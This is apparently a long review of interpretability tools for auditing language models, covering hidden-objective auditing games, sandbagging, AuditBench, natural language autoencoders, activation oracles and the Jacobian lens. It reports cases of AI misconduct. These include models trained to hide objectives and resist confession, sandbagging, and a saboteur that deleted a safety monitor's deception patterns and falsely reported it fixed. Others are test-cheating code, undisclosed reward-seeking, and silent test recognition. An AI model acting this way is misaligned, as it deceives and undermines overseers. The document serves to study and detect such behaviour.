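Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, examined an SAE without this advantage. They recreated the organism in Llama 3.3 70B from the same invented documents and trained it to hide its objective more effectively. The model almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret, and having it write as someone else no longer revealed the objective. They then analysed it with an SAE that Goodfire had trained on ordinary chats with the original Llama.

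Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's reply, one responded to many of the odd habits, including needless decimal places, film recommendations and country populations in brackets. It was also active on the invented documents. An SAE can therefore pick up the organism's behaviour without being trained on its data. However, in ordinary text the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and somewhat to machine learning. An auditor without the documents might notice that the odd habits share a feature, but would have little reason to connect it with reward models. The researchers did not run another blind game, so nobody knows whether this clue would have been enough. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, an independent follow-up, reports further features that distinguish this model's evasive replies from its confessions.

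The SAE was thus more than a search tool in what it could detect, but Team 1 used it largely as one.

### Replacing the human auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly to measure how much each tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that chats with the model, searches its training data and inspects its features. In one example, features suggested that a test model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

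The agent solved the reward-model game in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. At a 13 percent success rate, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

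These successes also seem to have depended on access to the organism's training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) contrast earlier work with their own auditing agents, which can find the objective even when neither the agent nor its interpretability tool had access to that data.

### Catching a saboteur from its conversations

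Auditing games in which the models had other flaws have had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones, even though they could examine the models' internals and train them further.

Anthropic's next test was easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. When a user asked one of them to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it deleted the patterns the monitor used to recognise deception and reported that the service was fixed. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to distinguish the three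 saboteurs from two benign models. The evidence was about 2,100 test conversations that an automated agent called Petri had conducted and scored.

Bowman classified all five correctly. Petri's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged sabotage, but averaging hid this evidence. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage instead of 1, the average rises by less than 0.09 (9 × 20 / 2,100). The benign models also misbehaved more often than the Claude models Anthropic had released, which made the saboteurs even harder to distinguish by their averages. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

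This is reassuring about crude sabotage. But a model might leave no incriminating conversations if it makes its sabotage look like honest mistakes, or if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Auditors would most want evidence from inside the model in those cases.

### AuditBench: 56 hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether internal tools provide such evidence on a larger set of model organisms. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing programs that pass the given tests without solving the problem. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Before this step, the models trained on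 documents confressed on about 51 percent of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9 percent. The stronger method, which also penalises confessions directly, reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 percent, according to the team's summary of the work.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it could make ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

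| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuations, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports of Petri's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

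The best tools do not need access to activations. The five that do were useful mainly on the easiest group, models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The most successful of the five were *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a form of steering based on confessions. SAEs gave little benefit in any group. These were Goodfire's SAEs for the original Llama, so the result fits the view that SAEs work best when trained on the organism's data, but it does not test that view directly because AuditBench includes no SAEs trained that way.

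SAEs helped in some cases. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without tools and in 8 with SAE features, several of which concerned regulation and AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 with prefill attacks and a helper. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. The agent found the answer when it had the model write users' messages, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

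A tool can also produce good evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. The agent never used plain-text continuations in two thirds of the attempts that offered them without a helper. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to flaws they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. For the model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. A more capable agent might get much more out of the same features, so the low success rate of SAEs partly reflects Haiku's skill as an investigator.

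### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Anthropic stated the sycophantic objective explicitly in the training documents, whereas a real objective might develop gradually from many examples that never mention it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which makes the change easier for internal tools to detect. Planted flaws may also be too hard to find in another respect, because developers do not normally train their models to resist auditors.

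In AuditBench, the agent's success rate depended heavily on how the same 14 behaviours were trained into the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2 percent on models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. If the method of planting a flaw can more than halve the success rate, a result from one model with a planted flaw is weak evidence of how an audit would do on a flaw that nobody planted.

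It can also be hard to tell whether an internal tool adds anything to a good conversation. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request if logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool, and had to predict further ones. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

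√(I / 2),

where I is the information, in natural units, that the tool's output gives about a new decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the model's own explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

In the experiments, when models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they did not, methods based on gradients, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had no reliable benefit. They mostly showed which facts were in the input, such as a risk score of 90, rather than which ones determined the answer. The rules were artificial and the models small, so this does not show that SAEs would fail to find a broader aim in a larger model.

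The closest test on natural behaviour comes from CHIVE (2026), a project of Anthropic's Fellows Program. CHIVE collects unexpected behaviours that nobody planted and tests which changes to the prompt stop them. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these tests no better than agents that only read the conversation. But CHIVE had already found the behaviour and the conversation for the agents, and finding them may be the hardest part of a real audit.

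## Natural language autoencoders and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder gets a list of numbered features and still has to work out what each one means. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead turns an activation into a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. They had already used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February.

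### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector. Researchers insert the activation into this prompt in place of one special token's starting vector, and the verbalizer writes four or five snippets of text. The second model, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It tries to rebuild the activation from the snippets alone.

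Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the version rebuilt from the explanation z:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R is the reconstructor, and every h has been scaled to length 1. Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

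Suppose there are only two activations, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), and each is a squared distance of 0.36 from it. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3), its squared error is 0.09 each time, so the FVE is 1 − 0.09/0.36 = 0.75, compared with 1 for perfect reconstruction.

Two copies of the model cannot do this task without further training. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it outputs nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to the cut. They prompt it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so its answers are guesses. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation,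 and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The two models then train together, without summaries. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of explanations that lead to smaller errors. The reconstructor learns from the same examples to rebuild activations more accurately. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. After training, Anthropic's NLAs had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The explanations also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although Opus 4.6's score on one of them rose only from 83 to 86 percent.

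Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and use. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to run the verbalizer on.

### Why the text need not be true

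The training objective rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. It does not reward text that is true, or even readable. Imagine a verbalizer that writes "law" wherever it should write "cooking" and the reverse, paired with a reconstructor that has learned to swap the words back. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a human reader would be misled about every recipe and contract. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. For any reversible relabelling π of the texts, a reconstructor that first undoes π gives

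R′(π(z)) = R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z),

so the loss and the FVE stay the same. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee what a person learns from an explanation.

In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their finished NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their order and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly. Translation would probably destroy a hidden code, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the rough meaning of the words.

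But sentences with ordinary meanings can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from explaining it. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first is that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case the second could be wrong or missing without affecting the score.

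*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study from the MATS research training programme, tested two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one with an ordinary warm start and one with a warm start on deliberately false statements written by Claude. The second reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the first's 0.70, although a grader found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible. Even for the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent after joint training, so the joint training had made its claims less accurate.

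The false explanations were often vaguely on topic, and they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. That may be enough for a good reconstruction, since an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Joint training does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared within 100 training steps. The model and dataset were small, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so a higher FVE does not mean more truthful text.

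### Why Claude replied in Russian

Anthropic's researchers cannot rely on the reconstruction score, so they treat explanations as hypotheses and test them in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the model's pre-release tests, includes two behaviours that NLAs helped to investigate.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. According to the NLA explanations, the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was Russian. The mention of vodka probably didn't cause this, since the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

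The researchers then counted references to languages in the explanations for five such conversations, each with a different language. The explanations persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, long before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for subtle signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this mistake.

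This is one of the best results for NLAs, because the explanations led to a specific prediction about the data that could easily have been wrong. The finding does not depend on the exact wording of any explanation.

### When the tool returned 492

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

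The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to this stored answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the stored answer with an *attribution graph*, a map of the internal steps that lead to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing a model's MLP blocks with a dictionary of features trained to produce the same outputs. Each active feature is a node, and an arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another. For example, if "Texas" has a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the method keeps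 only the most influential parts. Keeping a tenth of the nodes typically preserves about 80 percent of the behaviour the full graph explains.

The replacement model may not work the same way as the real model, so researchers test a graph by changing features in the real model. Šekrst and Geld describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The original method also holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why.

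In the graph for Opus, features for "ends in 91" were active on the arithmetic problem, before any tool call. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output, but the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer. This is good evidence about where 491 came from, though the conclusion about intent is less certain because it depends on where the NLA happened to mention deception.

### Changing the model by editing its explanation

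An NLA also offers a more direct causal test. Researchers can edit an explanation, run both versions through the reconstructor and steer the model with the difference:

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation of Opus 4.6 already referred to a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then steered the model at that single token. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

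Steering towards "mouse" might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. When the researchers changed the reward in the explanation to a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

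Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but they do not accept that it must be a belief. The steering vector may act like an extra instruction that even numbers are bad, which would lead the model to respond in the same way.

### Measuring suspicion that goes unspoken

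A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and this *evaluation awareness* may change how it behaves. According to passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Opus 4.6 became somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse when Anthropic suppressed the relevant internal representations. Anthropic notes that the model may recognise misuse partly by thinking about tests, in which case it could show the same caution in real conversations.

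Searching a model's written reasoning for words like "test" detects awareness of being tested only when the model writes it down. In a scenario where Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, Opus declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. A language model graded whether the explanation for each token referred to a test, and one positive grade was enough to mark the whole transcript as aware. The grader counted "this is a safety evaluation context" but not "Indian chemistry exam format", which only describes the task. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of the 186 explanations they also graded by hand.

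The team applied the measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. In 10 of them, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The model voiced awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts only in the blackmail scenario. The table combines the paper's result for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with figures from the company's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

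| Transcripts | Share marked as aware |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions during coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

The 4 percent for Claude Code is two transcripts out of 50, and in both, people were discussing how to design evaluations. The researchers treat it as approximate background noise. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1 to about 14 percent, so a result just above 5 percent means little. The 26 percent on SWE-bench is much harder to dismiss as noise, especially because some explanations named the benchmark.

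Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure changes when it should. They first steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding this direction increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction reduced measured awareness. This shows that the NLA can detect the direction, but it doesn't show how often the direction is present without steering.

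For the other test, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Šekrst and Geld point out that these results would look the same if the NLA were detecting artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark, and the model had no belief about being tested. This is a fair objection to the word "awareness", but it matters less to a developer who wants to know which version of an evaluation looks more like real use.

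### Why 26 percent is not a probability

A score of 26 percent does not mean that the model is 26 percent sure it is in a test, or that it recognises 26 percent of tests. The figure depends heavily on the decision to count a transcript if any of 50 explanations is positive. If each explanation has a probability q of a positive grade, independently of the others, the share of marked transcripts is

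1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

This is about 5 percent when q is 0.1 percent and 39 percent when q is 1 percent. Reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the first figure to almost 10 percent without any change in the model.

The measure can also underestimate awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less than the model openly expressed. Replies there were thousands of tokens long, and the sentence about a test was a small part of each, so a sample of 50 random tokens would often miss it. More worryingly, explanations for tokens right next to such a sentence did not mention a test either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

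Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but the question might prompt it to notice clues it had overlooked while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. The researchers expect NLAs to be less vulnerable to both problems, and they acknowledge that linear probes might also be less vulnerable.

### Finding the hidden objective without the training data

The people and AI agents who found the hidden objective in the auditing game had access to the documents that taught the model about reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that access. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text and gave them to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original game. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases.

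Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. It did not reliably help in any version of the test.

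NLAs were less useful when the agent could search the training data. They still improved the agent's success rate when it had all the training data. When it had only the pretraining data, the agent found the invented documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA was almost a distraction. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

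The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on them. Some of the information in the verbalizer's output may therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. This might not matter to an auditor, since the clue was correct either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence that an NLA can read a secret from activations alone.

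Success also depended on the choice of layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Anthropic's main evaluations of the method used a layer two thirds of the way through, but explanations from NLAs trained at that depth mentioned particular biases and not reward models. An auditor with a new model would not know in advance which layer to choose, and training an NLA for each one would be very expensive.

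### Themes, repetition and invented details

NLA explanations often contain made-up details. For the couplet about the rabbit, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage did not mention, although the source was about the right dynasty.

For Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims in the explanations about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about other details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore gave weight to the persistent references to Russian and would give little to a single quotation. Even a repeated claim could be false, though, because the verbalizer could make the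 same mistake at every token.

The reconstructor is of limited use for finding false claims. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims were very noisy. The share of false claims also stayed roughly constant throughout training, so longer training alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

All these tests concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the transcript. Claims about the model's own reasoning, such as whether it suspects it is being tested, matter most to an auditor and are much harder to check. Denamganaï studied both kinds of claim using public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

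In the first experiment, a language model wrote a true description of some aspect of a conversation, then made eight false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge had to find the true one using only the NLA explanation. Because the descriptions themselves might contain clues, Denamganaï also tested the judge with an explanation from an unrelated conversation. If the judge scored 0.56 with the unrelated explanation and 0.615 with the right one, the gain would be (0.615 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 12 percent of the possible improvement.

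The actual gain was 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. With the transcript instead of the explanation, the gain was 92 to 100 percent. Explanations were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations a description came from, with gains of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen. So the explanations conveyed the general subject well but didn't help much in telling which of two similar claims was true.

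The other experiment tested whether the explanations reveal a fact about the model's processing. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and ran the models again without them to see whether the hints had caused the answers. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Although these NLAs are for much smaller models than Opus 4.6, an auditor should not conclude that a model has no hidden problems just because its explanations contain nothing suspicious.

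### Activation oracles and the problem of leading questions

An auditor who already has a specific suspicion can use an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation v into the oracle's prompt by adding it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

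h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The prompt also contains a question, such as whether a statement is true. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about the instructions a model received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of their four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or outperformed every other method, including methods that only question the model.

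But a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible reply without using the activation. An NLA gets no such cue, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, produced a confident but fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

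*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a study by researchers in the MATS programme, shows how easily such answers can be mistaken for insight. The researchers took identical phrases from replies to complete problems and to problems with essential information missing. The model's internal state should have differed between the two, but the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept suggesting 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369. However, it detected a slight change from steering before the change was visible in the model's text.

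Some apparent successes may come from *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby words and answers from them. It can also rely on what it learned in its own training. On topics that Chinese models avoid, the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends repeating every test without the activation as a control. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and tokens at once.

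NLAs can also find secret words without a question to guide them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping models and had an NLA explain the difference, which recovered the word for most of the models. An existing NLA also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining. This matters because training a new verbalizer for every version would cost more than the audit, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes. However, the NLA was worse at detecting emergent misalignment than the best methods designed to compare two models.

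## The Jacobian lens: reading the words a model is disposed to say

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in whole sentences, but they take a lot of compute to train and their descriptions often contain made-up details. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, takes much less compute and gives only a ranked list of words. The top words are those that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either next or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

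### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To predict the next token, a transformer rescales the residual stream after the last layer and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied the same step to activations from earlier layers:

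logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This *logit lens* works reasonably well in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and by then the vector is close to its final form. In early layers the results are often meaningless. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens did not produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, a feature may have different directions at different layers, which Belrose and colleagues call *representational drift*.

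Their *tuned lens* corrects for drift with a separate linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. But this training can hide the steps that lead to the output. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A researcher would want to see "spider", but the map can reduce its error by turning signs of "spider" into "eight". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens did tend to skip to the output in this way, and they consider it less useful than the logit lens for studying intermediate steps.

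### How the J-lens works

The J-lens instead measures the effect of small changes. If we slightly change the activation at one token, the final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones also change. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the final vector's i-th number per unit of change in the activation's j-th number. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over tokens t, and over the same and later tokens t′:

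J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged. Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt.

For a small example, take vectors with two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "legs" with the row (1, 0) and "spider" with the row (0, 1). The activation is h = (3, 1). On two prompts, the Jacobians have these rows:

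(0.4, 0.0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.0, 0.2), (1.0, 0.2)

Their average J has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3), so

J h = (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) = (0.7, 3.0).

| | Vector | Score for "legs" | Score for "spider" | After rescaling and softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | "legs" 71%, "spider" 29% |
| J-lens | (0.7, 3.0) | 0.7 | 3.0 | "legs" 26%, "spider" 74% |

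The first number at this layer mainly affects the second number at the last layer. The logit lens does not account for this, so it ranks the wrong word first.

Including later tokens also helps. According to Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), this accounts for most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation, gives the example of a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" and recalls "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later.

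Each token has a direction at each layer, which is its row of W_U J_ℓ. In the example, the direction for "spider" is (0.9, 0.3). The *J-space* consists of all the vectors that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. The number is limited because there are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of all the directions could produce any vector. The part of a real activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the words the lens gives become meaningful a little over a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they are mostly predictions of the next token.

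In between, the lens can show a calculation in progress. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in somewhat later layers, and finally the answer, 49.

### Swapping one concept for another

A word on the list might be only a by-product of the computation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped it for "ant" by writing the activation as an amount of the spider direction, an amount of the ant direction and a remainder, and exchanging the two amounts.

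Suppose the spider direction is (1, 0, 0), the ant direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (2, 0, 5). The amounts are 2 and 0, and the remainder is (0, 0, 5). After the swap, the activation is

0 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (1.2, 1.6, 5).

In the real model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap used a random replacement from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

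One swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Number swaps did especially badly, perhaps because the model's directions for small numbers differ from those the lens finds.

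Swapping an intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the swap doesn't work merely because the spider direction contains a little of "eight" and the ant direction a little of "six". If it did, both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They split this direction into a remainder and a J-space part, which typically had 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance. The table shows how often the answer followed the swap on 90 questions.

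| Part swapped | Answer followed the swap |
| --- | --- |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part thus has most of the effect, despite its small share of the variance.

### What Claude can do without the J-space

The researchers next suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers. They left in place the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not just stop the model from saying its answer.

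| Task | Sonnet 4.5 with the J-space suppressed |
| --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, finding an answer in a passage | At or near its normal score, even under the heaviest ablation |
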